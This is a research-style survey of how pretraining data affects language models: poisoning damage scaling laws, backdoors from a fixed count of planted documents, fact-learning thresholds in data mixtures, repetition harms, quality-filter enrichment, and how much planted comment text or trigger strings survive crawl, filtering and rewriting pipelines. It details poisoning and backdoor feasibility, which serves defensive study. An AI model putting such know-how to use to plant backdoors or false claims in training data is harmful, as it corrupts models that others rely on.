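Planted text can also make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how this damage grows with the poisoned share of the training data. They measured it with perplexity:

perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

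The team trained pairs of models with the same design, amount of text and training schedule. A fraction ε of one model's training tokens was corrupted. The damage is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text:

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1

The results approximately followed a power law,

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where C and a are fitted constants. If a is 1, doubling the poisoned share doubles the damage, and if a is 2, it quadruples the damage. The fitted exponent was not a whole number, and both constants changed with model size and over the course of training. The shares were larger than in backdoor studies, because the aim was to measure general damage.

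### Why a smooth loss gives an exponent of 2

The fractional exponent is surprising because a standard argument gives exactly 2. Consider a model with one parameter, and let x be its distance from the value that is best for clean text. Near that value, a smooth clean loss looks like the bottom of a bowl:

clean loss = constant + (h/2) × x²

The poisoned text has its lowest loss somewhere else, so at this point its loss has a slope s:

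poisoned loss = constant + s × x

Training minimizes the weighted average of the two, with weights 1 − ε and ε. Setting the slope of that average to zero gives

(1 − ε) × h × x + ε × s = 0, so x ≈ −ε × s/h

The parameter moves in proportion to the poisoned share. Substituting this into the clean loss gives a rise of

(h/2) × x² ≈ ε² × s²/(2h)

The loss is flat at its minimum, so a small move away from it raises the loss very little, and the rise grows with the square of the move. For small changes, the rise is almost equal to Δ, which makes a equal to 2.

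Halder and colleagues prove this for any number of parameters, as long as the losses are smooth, the clean loss curves upward in every direction, and training reaches the lowest point. If training stops early, the clean loss still has a slope, which adds a term proportional to ε. They argue that this cannot explain the fractional exponents either. Over a narrow range of shares, though, a sum of ε and ε² terms could look like a power between 1 and 2.

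### How heavy tails change the exponent

Their alternative explanation relies on heavy-tailed data, in which extreme values are rare but carry much of the information. The chance that a value exceeds u falls slowly, as u^(−q), so extreme values are more common when q is smaller.

Suppose a learner limits the influence of any one example by capping values at some level τ. A low cap throws away real information from rare examples, which causes an error of about τ^(−(q−1)). A high cap gives poisoned examples more influence, which causes an error of about ε × τ. The best cap balances the two:

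τ^(−(q−1)) = ε × τ, so τ = ε^(−1/q)

Each error is then about ε^((q−1)/q). The loss still rises with the square of the error, so

a = 2(q − 1)/q = 2 − 2/q

The exponent is fractional because the best cap itself depends on the poisoned share. This formula applies when each parameter has plenty of data. If the number of parameters instead grows in proportion to the data, each parameter learns from only a few examples, and one poisoned example can spoil it. Halder and colleagues derive an exponent of q/(q + 2) for that case. The table shows the difference when q is 3.

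| Assumptions | Exponent a | Reduction in damage if the poisoned share falls tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth loss | 2 | 100-fold |
| Heavy tails, plenty of data per parameter | 4/3 | About 22-fold |
| Heavy tails, parameters in proportion to data | 3/5 | About 4-fold |

The two heavy-tailed formulas come from a simplified regression model, and simulations of that model agree with them. Their connection to language models is less certain. The team hypothesizes that limited training time acts like the cap, because a model never fully learns the patterns that only slightly affect its loss.

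The power law alone does not show that quality depends on the share of poisoned text rather than the number of poisoned tokens. The two models in each comparison trained on the same number of tokens, so doubling the poisoned share also doubled the number of poisoned tokens. The argument for share is theoretical. Training minimizes an average over all the text, and poisoned text has a weight of ε in that average whether it makes up a million tokens out of a billion or a billion out of a trillion. If training reaches the minimum of that average, only the share matters. Real runs stop earlier, which may be why the constants keep changing.

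A backdoor can have a strong effect without causing this kind of damage, because ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger. Souly and colleagues trained a late Pythia checkpoint on five batches containing only planted text, followed by 995 clean batches. The model's accuracy on eight standard benchmarks changed by at most one percentage point. Hubble's inserted texts didn't reduce general ability either.

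### Which outcomes follow the count?

The evidence supports a different answer for each outcome.

| Outcome | Best predictor so far | What experiments have established | What is still conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with an unusual trigger | Count | A fixed share does not decide success in models of up to 13 billion parameters | That the same count will work in much longer runs |
| Memorization of a unique text | Count and share together | More clean text weakens memorization at a fixed count | That share alone is enough, and that forgetting is the cause |
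| Quality on ordinary text | Share | Damage rises roughly as a power of the poisoned share when the amount of training is fixed | That count has no separate effect, and that heavy tails explain the exponent |

A private passage with 16 copies is probably safer in a commercial model trained on 1,000 tokens per parameter than in Hubble's 8-billion-parameter models, which were trained on at most 60. But the backdoor results give no similar reason to expect that 250 planted documents would stop working. An experiment could settle much of this by putting unique passages and a backdoor into the same training runs and increasing the clean text to commercial amounts while keeping the model's size fixed. If forgetting explains the difference, the number of documents needed for the backdoor should eventually rise too.

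## How large a share does a small source need to be learned?

Adding clean text to a training run lowers a small source's share, which weakened memorization in Hubble. A developer could raise the source's mixture weight to compensate. But experiments on invented facts suggest that a model may learn almost nothing from a source until its share passes a threshold, even if each fact appears thousands of times. Passing the threshold may also require repeating the source so often that the model gets worse at everything else.

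### A threshold in the share

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained models on biographies of invented people mixed with educational web pages. Each person had a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Each time a biography appeared in training, its five sentences were in a new order, each in one of five wordings. To test recall, the researchers gave the model the start of a sentence about a person and counted its completion as correct only if it matched exactly. Guessing would score about 0.4%.

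The team used Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy for the 70-million-parameter model, trained on 32 billion tokens with 320,000 biographies. The exposure counts are approximate.

| Share of biographies | Exposures per biography | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 0.4% |
| 20% | 200 | 0.4% |
| 25% | 250 | 0.8% |
| 30% | 300 | 7.3% |
| 35% | 350 | 27.5% |
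| 40% | 400 | 40.4% |
| 45% | 450 | 58.1% |

The count and the share rise together here, so these results can't show which one matters. To separate them, the researchers did another set of runs in which they trained the same model at three shares and shortened the runs with larger shares, so that each biography appeared about 400 times in every run.

| Share of biographies | Training tokens | Accuracy |
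|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64 billion | 0.5% |
| 40% | 32 billion | 39.7% |
| 80% | 16 billion | 87.1% |

With the count fixed, changing the share moved accuracy from chance level to mostly correct answers in this experiment, but it had little effect in the backdoor experiments.

Longer training did not make up for a low share. Gu and colleagues extended the run with a 20% share to 512 billion tokens, which gave each biography about 3,000 exposures, but accuracy stayed near zero. Above the threshold, the model did learn. If only the number of exposures mattered, halving the share would double the training needed to reach a given accuracy, but the increase was larger. For shares between 30% and 55%, they fitted a curve in which the training needed for 40% accuracy is proportional to the share to the power −3.84, so halving the share would require about 14 times as much training and about seven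 times as many exposures. At a 25% share, the model needed more than 2.9 times as much training as this curve predicts.

Accuracy also jumped when the researchers kept the share fixed and increased the size of the model. It stayed near zero up to some size and then rose quickly to above 60%, and this size was smaller when the share was larger. The 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models also showed a threshold in the share, although their runs were much shorter and used only 20,000 and 10,000 biographies. The researchers found the same pattern when they mixed exercises on calculating the slope of a line into a collection of math pages, so the effect is not limited to memorized facts.

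A share of 20% sounds large, but 320,000 people divide it between them. Each biography made up only about 0.00006% of the training text.

### Why facts compete with web text

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by treating a model as having limited capacity to store information. Training lowers the average loss over all the text, so a fully trained model should use each bit of capacity where it lowers that average most.

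Suppose the facts make up a share r of the training text, and any given fact comes up with frequency p within that share. Storing one bit of information about a fact lowers the average loss by

r × p

This saving is the same for every bit until the model has stored all the facts. Web text behaves differently, because a model learns its most useful patterns first and gains less from each further bit. If the loss on web text follows a power law in capacity M,

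web loss = C + A × M^(−α)

then the slope of this curve gives the saving from one more bit. Web text makes up the remaining 1 − r of the training data, so the saving on the average is

(1 − r) × α × A × M^(−(α+1))

Facts are worth storing only if their saving is larger:

r × p > (1 − r) × α × A × M^(−(α+1))

Dividing both sides by p × (1 − r) gives the critical share:

r/(1 − r) = α × A / (p × M^(α+1))

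When r is small, the left side is close to r, so the critical share falls as 1/M^(α+1). A model below the critical size uses all its capacity for web text. Above that size, each additional bit of capacity helps more on facts than on web text until the model has stored every fact. The extra capacity therefore all goes to facts, which is why accuracy jumps.

Whether a model learns a particular fact depends on r × p, the fact's frequency in the whole training mix, so the frequency p matters as much as the share r. If a source has S equally common facts, p is proportional to 1/S, so a source with twice as many facts needs twice the share when shares are small. Larger models should need a much lower frequency. This may be why Hubble's 8-billion-parameter model could learn biographies that took up a far smaller part of its training data.

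To test the exponent, the researchers gave 10,000 biographies very unequal frequencies within a source that made up 1% of training. For each model size, they found the frequency at which accuracy dropped below 80%. This critical frequency was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.152. The theory predicts an exponent of α + 1, and a separate fit to the loss on web text gave α = 0.283, so the predicted exponent is 1.283, fairly close to the measured one. By the measured exponent, a model ten times as large should be able to learn facts about 14 times as rare, compared with about 19 times by the predicted exponent.

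The theory does less well at linking two of the main experiments. A model with 410 million parameters, trained with 1.28 million biographies, was 5.9 times as large as the 70-million-parameter model and had four times as many people to learn. The formula predicts a critical share of about 12% to 15% for the larger model, but it learned almost nothing at 30% and reached 80% accuracy at 40%. Insufficient training may explain the gap, because the formula assumes a fully trained model and each biography had appeared only about 75 times at the 30% share. However, extending a run at a 20% share to about 200 exposures per biography did not help.

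Gu and colleagues found a similar trend in three families of commercial models. They asked the models about real people and things, and used Wikipedia page views to estimate roughly how often each subject comes up on the web. Larger models could answer questions about less popular subjects, and the popularity threshold again followed an approximate power law. Real sources mix easy and hard facts, which have different thresholds, so a developer might see gradual improvement across a whole source even if each fact has a sharp threshold.

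### A constant count can hide a threshold

If a theory based on share is right for facts, the number of exposures needed could still look constant in some experiments. Under the Chinchilla rule, the number of training tokens grows in proportion to model size, so

exposures needed ∝ critical frequency × training tokens ∝ M^(−(α+1)) × M = M^(−α)

With α at 0.283, making a model 22 times larger, as in the main backdoor experiment, would cut the critical share more than fiftyfold but the number of exposures needed only about 2.4-fold. The constant count of 250 documents therefore does not by itself rule out a threshold of this kind. The tests that varied the amount of clean data for a single model are better evidence against one.

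The theory may also explain why backdoors and facts differ. All the planted documents teach the same rule, which should take little capacity to store, while each biography adds five more facts.

### Keeping fewer facts or shortening them

The threshold depends on how often each fact appears, so a developer can get a model to learn a source without increasing the source's mixture weight. Gu and colleagues offer two remedies, and the first is to discard some of the facts at random. The table shows results for the 410-million-parameter model with a 20% share. Accuracy is measured over all 1.28 million people, including those the team removed from training.

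| People kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1,280,000 | 0.4% |
| 800,000 | 1.2% |
| 720,000 | 39.8% |
| 640,000 | 37.5% |
| 320,000 | 23.5% |

With 320,000 people kept, the highest possible score is about 25%, so the model had learned over 90% of what remained. In the same results, adding 80,000 people to a set of 720,000 at a fixed mixture weight stopped the model from learning almost any of them.

Raising the weight instead worked badly. With every biography included at a 30% share, the model still learned almost nothing about the people, and its average score on five standard tests was 2.1 percentage points lower than that of a model trained on web text alone. With half the people and a 20% share, the average was 1.0 point lower.

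The second remedy is to restate facts in fewer words. To test it, the team continued training a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on data that included the opening paragraphs of about 275,000 real Wikipedia biographies, with ten paraphrases of each. They then added short entries containing only a name, birth date and occupation, while keeping the whole source at 10% of training. The model made fewer passes over the enlarged source, but each fact came up more often because it took up fewer tokens on average.

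Short entries equal to 10% of the original text roughly doubled the frequency of each fact and quadrupled the number of facts learned. Raising that to 30% roughly tripled the frequency and increased the number learned twentyfold, a disproportionate gain, as a threshold would produce. Removing half the biographies instead quadrupled the number learned. In both cases, general test scores stayed close to those of a model trained on the full, unshortened source.

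The test covered only the year and month of birth, which the short entries state directly, so the gain may not extend to the rest of the biographies' contents. Random removal has a more obvious drawback, since the model is never trained on the facts that the developer discards.

### How much repetition is harmless?

Giving a small source a large weight means training on it for many epochs. The 70-million-parameter model had to go through its biographies about 300 times before it began to learn them. The wording of those biographies changed with each pass, whereas most real sources repeat word for word.

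Repeating a whole training set a few times does little harm. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models, with up to 8.7 billion parameters, on parts of C4. Their largest model made four passes over 44 billion tokens and finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than that of the same model after one pass over 178 billion. To describe how repeated text loses value, the team fitted the formula

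D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. The constant R* came out at about 15, which gives these values:

| Passes over the data | Equivalent passes over fresh text |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| No limit | 16 |

In this formula, extra passes can become useless but never harmful. Yet in the team's own experiments, some models got worse partway through training when the data was repeated 44 times. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds a term for this damage. Each further epoch does more harm than the last, and the harm grows faster for larger models and smaller datasets. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion from a simplified regression model,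 in which the number of useful passes grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size. Four passes is therefore a reasonable guide for a large corpus but may not suit a small source.

These experiments repeated all the training data equally. A mixture usually repeats one small part while most of the text appears once or twice.

### Damage from repeating a small part

Repeating a small part of the data can do more damage than leaving it out. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens, usually with 90% fresh text and 10% copies of a small subset. The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats. When a subset equal to 0.1% of the training tokens appeared 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters did about as well as a model half its size trained without repeated data.

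A rough calculation by Hernandez and colleagues shows why training might lead to this result. The 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0 per token on ordinary text, and a model half the size has a loss of about 2.2. If the larger model memorizes the repeated tenth perfectly, its loss there is zero. Suppose this takes up so much capacity that it does only as well as the smaller model on everything else. Its average loss is then

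0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly below 2.0, so memorizing the repeated text improves the average even though the model gets much worse at ordinary text. As with the biography threshold, the explanation is competition for capacity. Learning the biographies below the threshold reduced the loss too little for the model to store them, while memorizing the repeated text reduces it enough to displace more useful knowledge.

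The worst case is a subset of intermediate size repeated an intermediate number of times. The model cannot memorize a very large subset that repeats only a few times, and memorizing a tiny subset that repeats thousands of times takes little capacity.

Average loss can understate the damage from repeated data. Hernandez and colleagues measured how well models continued a paragraph that had already appeared several times in the prompt, a skill that doesn't depend on having seen the paragraph in training. With 3% repeated data at the most harmful number of repeats, models did as badly on this test as models up to three times smaller trained without repeated data, though their loss on ordinary text was no worse than that of a model about 15% smaller.

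The 2022 experiments used the same number of tokens for every model size, so the largest models were trained on few tokens for their size. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, by Jessica Chudnovsky and colleagues, reran the test in June 2026 with training sets that grew with the model. The team trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters and kept repeated text at 10% of training tokens. They varied only how many documents were repeated and how often, from a few copies each of many documents to thousands of copies each of a few.

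The worst setting raised the loss by a median of 3.1% across model sizes and training lengths. Loss falls slowly as compute increases, so even a small rise can cancel the gains from a lot of training. At the worst setting, the 344-million-parameter model did only as well as a clean run using 67% of the compute. Processing the repeated tokens took only 10% of the compute, so the repetition wasted far more than that.

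| Parameters | Worst number of repeats | Unique tokens in the repeated part | Compute wasted at the worst setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 million | About 1,400 | About 50,000 | 19% |
| 344 million | About 155 | About 4.5 million | 33% |

The 67% figure is less certain than the general pattern. Chudnovsky and colleagues ran each setting once and converted loss into compute using a curve fitted to six clean runs.

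The most damaging number of repeats fell almost in inverse proportion to model size. Extending the fitted trend to 7 billion parameters gives about eight repeats, within the range developers use when they upsample documents after deduplication. But a model of that size is 20 times larger than the largest one tested, and the same trend gives fewer than one repeat above roughly 60 billion parameters, which makes no sense. The estimate also assumes that repeated text makes up 10% of training. The trend is a reason to test moderate repetition in large models, but it can't be used to estimate how much damage to expect.

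A developer short of good text can also relax the quality filter. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), this worked better than repeating the best text too many times.

### Why small trials can mislead

Developers usually choose mixture weights using trial models much smaller than the final one. Ettinger and colleagues used small models to choose Olmo 3's mixture. They tuned the weights of web topics on DCLM-baseline while their own web collection was unfinished, and expected the preferences to carry over.

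The biography experiments suggest that such trials could lead a developer to drop a source of rare facts that the final model would have learned. If a source is below the trial model's threshold, the model learns nothing from it, so raising its weight seems to have no benefit. A larger model might learn from the same source easily. If the measured exponent held over the whole range, going from 30 million to 7 billion parameters would lower the critical frequency about 500-fold.

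Short trials can mislead in the opposite direction, because a small source repeats less often in them. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) mixed web text with WikiText, a 117-million-token set of good Wikipedia articles, and looked for the mixture that gave the lowest loss on other articles of the same kind. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters trained on 3.74 billion tokens, the best mixture was 15% WikiText, which meant about five passes over it.

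In a trial with the same model and a sixteenth of the tokens, the best mixture was 100% WikiText. That meant only two passes over WikiText, so repetition did no harm. In the full run, with 16 times as many tokens, the same mixture would have meant 32 passes. Zhou and colleagues corrected this by also cutting WikiText to a sixteenth of its size in the trial. The trial's best weight was then within 10 percentage points of the best weight for the full run, compared with 85 points away before.

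The correction made predictions worse for their smallest model, which has 30 million parameters. That model did best with about 24 passes over WikiText in the full run, and a sixteenth of the source contained too little text for it to learn from. The best number of passes depends on model size, so choosing it from a trial with a very small model may result in far too much repetition for a larger one.

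Cutting the source also gives each remaining document 16 times the share of training tokens it would have in the full run, even though it appears the same number of times. In the biography experiments, an increase this large was enough to turn complete failure into successful learning. A shorter run can match either the full run's exposure count for each document or its share, but not both. Zhou and colleagues measured average loss, so their results don't show whether the trials overstated how many facts the model would learn.

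Training settings can also change which data looks best. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM and on a more strictly deduplicated version of it. The original did better at one learning rate, but the deduplicated version did better at a slightly higher one. Rankings were much more reliable when the trials used a very low learning rate, and the small model's ranking of 23 datasets then closely matched that of a tuned 1-billion-parameter model.

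Other studies have found that trials on smaller models carry over well to larger ones. In *Olmix* (2026), mixtures ranked in nearly the same order when tested on models with at least 15 million parameters as on 1-billion-parameter models, with a rank correlation of about 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement. Models with 1 million parameters were less reliable, at 0.73. *MergeMix* (2026) reports that a midtraining mixture chosen with an 8-billion-parameter model also worked well for one with 16 billion.

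These findings compare average performance, so they don't rule out failure on a rare source. Suppose a source makes up 1% of the test text and the model has a loss of 3 on every source. If better weights cut the loss on the rare source by a tenth, the average falls by only 0.003. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, changing the random seed alone could shift the loss by up to 0.0085. A trial could therefore rank whole mixtures correctly and still miss a large improvement on the rare source.

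Evidence also suggests that the best weights for this kind of material change with model size. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) found that the best share for knowledge-rich text grew as models became larger, while the best shares for math and code shrank. To find out whether a final model will learn a rare source, a developer would need to test trial models of several sizes on questions about that source.

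## What do quality filters do to rare content?

A mixture weight sets a whole source's share of the training data, and quality filters determine which of that source's pages the model sees. Most pages fail the filters, so a rare text's share depends heavily on how its pass rate compares with the average. Measured values of this ratio, called the enrichment factor, range from about 20 for leaked test questions to about 0.03 for pages that software labels as African American Language.

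### How developers build a quality classifier

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) used a very simple classifier to select documents for DCLM-baseline, the web dataset in several experiments described earlier. They built the classifier with fastText, which scores a document from its words and pairs of neighboring words, and trained it on about 400,000 documents. Half were good examples from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, and from high-scoring posts on a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The other half were random web pages that had already passed basic filters. They then scored the whole collection of web pages and kept the top 10%.

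The choice of good examples for the classifier made a large difference. Models with 7 billion parameters averaged 41.0 on 22 tasks when the classifier learned from these instructions and explanations, 37.5 when it learned from a mix of Wikipedia, books and web pages similar to the one used for GPT-3's filter, and 35.7 when it learned from Wikipedia alone. Keeping the top 20% of pages instead of the top 10% lowered the best score from 41.0 to 38.7. Human ratings of quality were of little help in finding good training data.

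To build FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3 70B, rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They told the model to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it wouldn't favor highly technical pages. They then trained a much smaller model to predict these ratings, ran it over all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, and kept pages with a predicted rating of 3 or more. That left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of FineWeb.

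A model with 1.71 billion parameters scored 37% on the MMLU exam after training on FineWeb-Edu, compared with 33% after training on FineWeb. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the score rose from 46% to 57%. But the small rating model makes a fair number of mistakes. Its F1 score was 82%. F1 combines precision, the fraction of kept pages that Llama would also have kept, with recall, the fraction of the pages Llama would have kept that the small model keeps. If precision and recall were equal, the small model would reject about 18% of the pages that Llama would have kept.

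One classifier responds to vocabulary and the other to signs of educational value, and a false page can have both.

### What the score measures

Developers often assume that a high-scoring page is one that resembles the good examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that this is only half right. If a classifier trains on equal numbers of good examples and ordinary web pages, and learns the difference perfectly, its score for a page is

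score = G / (G + W)

where G is how probable such a page is among the good examples and W is how probable it is among ordinary web pages. Dividing the top and bottom by W shows that the score depends only on the ratio G/W.

Rarity in itself doesn't lower a document's score under this formula. If knitting patterns make up 0.01% of the good examples and 0.001% of the web, their ratio is 10 and their score is 10/11, or 0.91. If product reviews make up 1% of the good examples and 2% of the web, their ratio is 0.5 and their score is 0.33. The knitting patterns score much higher, although product reviews are 100 times as common among the good examples.

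A real classifier has to estimate the ratio from its training examples. With 200,000 documents on each side, there would be about 20 knitting patterns among the good examples and two among the web pages. Much rarer kinds of page would not appear at all, and their scores would depend on which common kinds of page happen to use similar words. These scores are extrapolations, and the classifier's designers probably haven't checked them.

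Nait Saada and colleagues tested the ratio in practice by training 350-million-parameter models on the top-scoring part of a web collection, using several sets of good examples and a range of cutoffs. Stricter cutoffs generally improved accuracy on the easy version of the ARC test. But for most sets of good examples, the strictest cutoffs made the models worse at predicting those examples. In two cases, the models predicted them less accurately than a model trained on the unfiltered collection.

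To find out why, the team divided one set of good examples into tenths by classifier score. As the cutoff became stricter, models got steadily better at predicting the top tenth and much worse at predicting the bottom tenth, which consists of good examples that look like ordinary web text. The filter was in effect removing some of the kind of text it was meant to keep. The top tenth was also the most similar to the test questions, which explains how the models could improve on the test while getting worse at predicting the good examples as a whole.

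Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that such filters work mainly by removing bad pages, and that their scores reflect fit to benchmarks more than general quality. This could be a problem for a rare fact that appears only on an amateur's home page, because the page's resemblance to ordinary web writing lowers its score even if the fact is accurate and well explained.

### How far a filter can raise a share

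A filter's strictness limits how much it can enrich anything. No kind of text can have a pass rate above 100%, so if the filter keeps a fraction f of the corpus,

enrichment factor ≤ 1/f

A filter that keeps 10% of pages can raise a share at most tenfold, and one that keeps 5% at most twentyfold.

Questions from standard tests can reach this limit. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of English and French models, mixed such questions into a large web corpus and ranked everything with several classifiers. The classifiers that led to better models also tended to rank the test questions higher. With DCLM's classifier and a cutoff at the top 5%, a leaked question would be about 20 times as likely to appear in a training batch. Gaperon's own classifier gave test questions no significant advantage.

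An enrichment factor multiplies the amount of a given kind of text in the crawl, which may be very small. Li and colleagues retrained a 7-billion-parameter model after removing text from DCLM-baseline that overlapped with two tests. Its score rose slightly on both, from 51.8 to 52.7 on MMLU and from 77.9 to 78.4 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Although the filter favors leaked questions, they evidently weren't inflating those scores. In Hubble, by contrast, inserting a single complete question and answer was enough to raise accuracy on some tests.

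### Deliberate errors

Filters can also increase the share of text that developers would want to exclude. *Anti-AI in the Wild* collected 2,000 responses in August 2026 from a service that sends AI crawlers fluent text and code containing deliberate errors. Three annotators checked 322 of the responses and found at least one false claim, misused programming function or piece of broken logic in 68% of them. The study then ran the collection through reproductions of public pipelines.

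| Filter | Erroneous material kept | Comparison material kept | Enrichment factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM's classifier alone | 42.6% of text | 11.2% of English pages in the raw crawl | 3.8 |
| Full C4 pipeline | 50.8% of text | 15.3% of all pages in the raw crawl | 3.3 |
| Full FineWeb pipeline | 13.0% of text | 8.7% of all pages in the raw crawl | 1.5 |
| StarCoder2 code pipeline | 93.6% of code | 95.0% of raw GitHub code | 0.99 |

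The first row is the most striking, but it describes one step in isolation. After the full DCLM pipeline, 0.1% of the erroneous text survived, compared with 0.2% of the raw crawl. With 968 text documents in the test, 0.1% is a single document, so these two figures can't show whether the full pipeline enriches the erroneous text.

The factors for C4 and FineWeb overstate the problem, because the erroneous text is in English and only 28.1% of the raw crawl is. If practically all the surviving pages are English, C4 keeps about 54% of English pages and FineWeb about 31%. Relative to those rates, the factors fall to about 0.9 and 0.4. The 3.8 for DCLM's classifier is already relative to English pages, so that classifier does select for the erroneous text. The reason is probably style, since most of the text reads like technical documentation. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also scored it slightly higher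 on average than text from FineWeb (1.21 compared with 1.14).

The code filter did little to separate defective code from sound code. Defective code made up 66.5% of the audited code before filtering and 65.2% of what remained afterwards. The test assumes that the code would reach public repositories, where StarCoder2's developers collected their data. The researchers also ran three published poisoning datasets through the filters. Pass rates for the poisoned documents were within 6.4 percentage points of those for clean versions of the same documents.

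Evidence from a released dataset suggests that such simulations are realistic. Two of the Common Crawl crawls that FineWeb draws on contain 36 pages from a different source, a trap that feeds crawlers endless machine-generated nonsense. The researchers searched the more than 443 million FineWeb documents from those crawls and found one of the 36 pages. Their reproduction of the pipeline had kept 3.0% of the trap's archived pages, and at that rate about one of the 36 would survive.

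### Survival of public comments

Text can enter a training set as a comment on somebody else's web page. Graf and colleagues estimated how often such comments would reach the training data. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies the chance that a page has comments by the extraction and filter pass rates from the simulation described earlier. The researchers posted nothing on live websites. The last column of the table gives the fraction of all crawled pages left after each stage.

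| Stage | Pass rate | Left after this stage |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the language filters | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages, and the whole estimate is

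3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% = 0.13%

The team also ran a deduplication filter, which made no difference. It compared whole documents, and the pages containing the comments differed from one another.

Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, so planting simulated comments lowered survival only slightly. This makes sense for filters that score whole documents, because the simulated comments averaged 37.5 words and a page's score comes mostly from the rest of its text. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers could separate comments from the main text during extraction and filter them on their own.

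The 3.4% in the first row is probably too high for an actual campaign. It counts every page where the researchers detected comments, but in a larger sample only 23% of such pages had forms that accept comments without an account. Counting only those pages would cut the estimate to about 0.03%. Some sites would also block or delete automated comments, which the simulation didn't model.

In another respect the 0.13% is too low, because it is a fraction of crawled pages and the training set is much smaller than the crawl. In Olmo 3's pipeline, about 15% of all crawled pages passed the rule-based and language filters. In the simulation, 11.6% of the comment pages passed, an enrichment factor of roughly 0.75. If every page with comments carried a planted one, almost 2% of the documents remaining after these filters would contain it. Its share of tokens would be far smaller, since 37.5 words is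 about 50 tokens and a page may have a thousand. An estimate of poisoned pages is therefore a poor guide to the poisoned share of tokens, and studies that use different measures can't be compared until one is converted into the other. Graf and colleagues also trained models on text of this kind, but they set the poisoned share of tokens directly.

How outsiders' text gets onto a page strongly affects whether Common Crawl captures it. Advertising networks place such text on many websites, but they usually load it after the page opens, and Common Crawl saves the page before the text loads. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in the archive.

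### Rewriting as a filter

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Rewriting is meant to improve pages that have already passed the filters, but it also acts as a filter because it removes some content. Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of text in pages that had passed every earlier stage, using 257 to 310 pages for each kind, and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

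| Planted text | What the researchers looked for afterwards | Pages that kept it |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger followed by random characters | Trigger and random characters | 1.2% |
| A trigger followed by a repeated question | Word-for-word repetition | 1.0% |
| A trigger in a harmful exchange | The trigger | 6.7% |
| The same harmful exchange | The content of the answer | 70.0% |
| A claim that one company is better than a rival | The claim | 65.3% |

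Rewriting destroyed nearly all the odd strings and kept about two thirds of the meaning, so it should be a good defense against backdoors that depend on an exact trigger, including the gibberish backdoor that needed only 250 documents. It is a weak defense against false claims. Multiplying the previous estimate of 0.13% of crawled pages by 65.3% gives about 0.09%.

The same reasoning applies to text that nobody planted. Rewriting a private passage would make it harder for a model to recite, since paraphrases add much less to memorization than exact copies do, but the private fact in it would often survive. A rewriting model told to write like Wikipedia would presumably also replace dialect with standard English, though Graf and colleagues did not test this.

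### Dialects and unfavored topics

Filters remove much of the dialect text before any rewriting. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to look for African American Language, a rule-governed variety of English, in 12 training collections. It made up 0.03% of documents in FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, an enrichment factor of about 0.03. Since FineWeb-Edu kept about 9% of FineWeb's text, only around 0.3% of these documents passed the filter.

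The real loss is probably less than thirtyfold, because the classifier makes many mistakes. Native speakers who checked documents it had picked out of C4 found features of the dialect in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms and musicians' names, which an educational filter ought to remove, so part of the drop may come from removing spam.

Deas and colleagues also compared the dialects more directly by running 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web documents that the classifier had labeled African American Language with high confidence, and on an equal number in mainstream white American English. Thirteen of the filters gave the African American Language documents lower scores on average. These averages don't show how many documents each filter would remove at its usual cutoff. Most of the filters scored transcripts of natural conversation higher than song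 lyrics and social media posts, but few such transcripts are available online, so scoring them higher does little to preserve the dialect.

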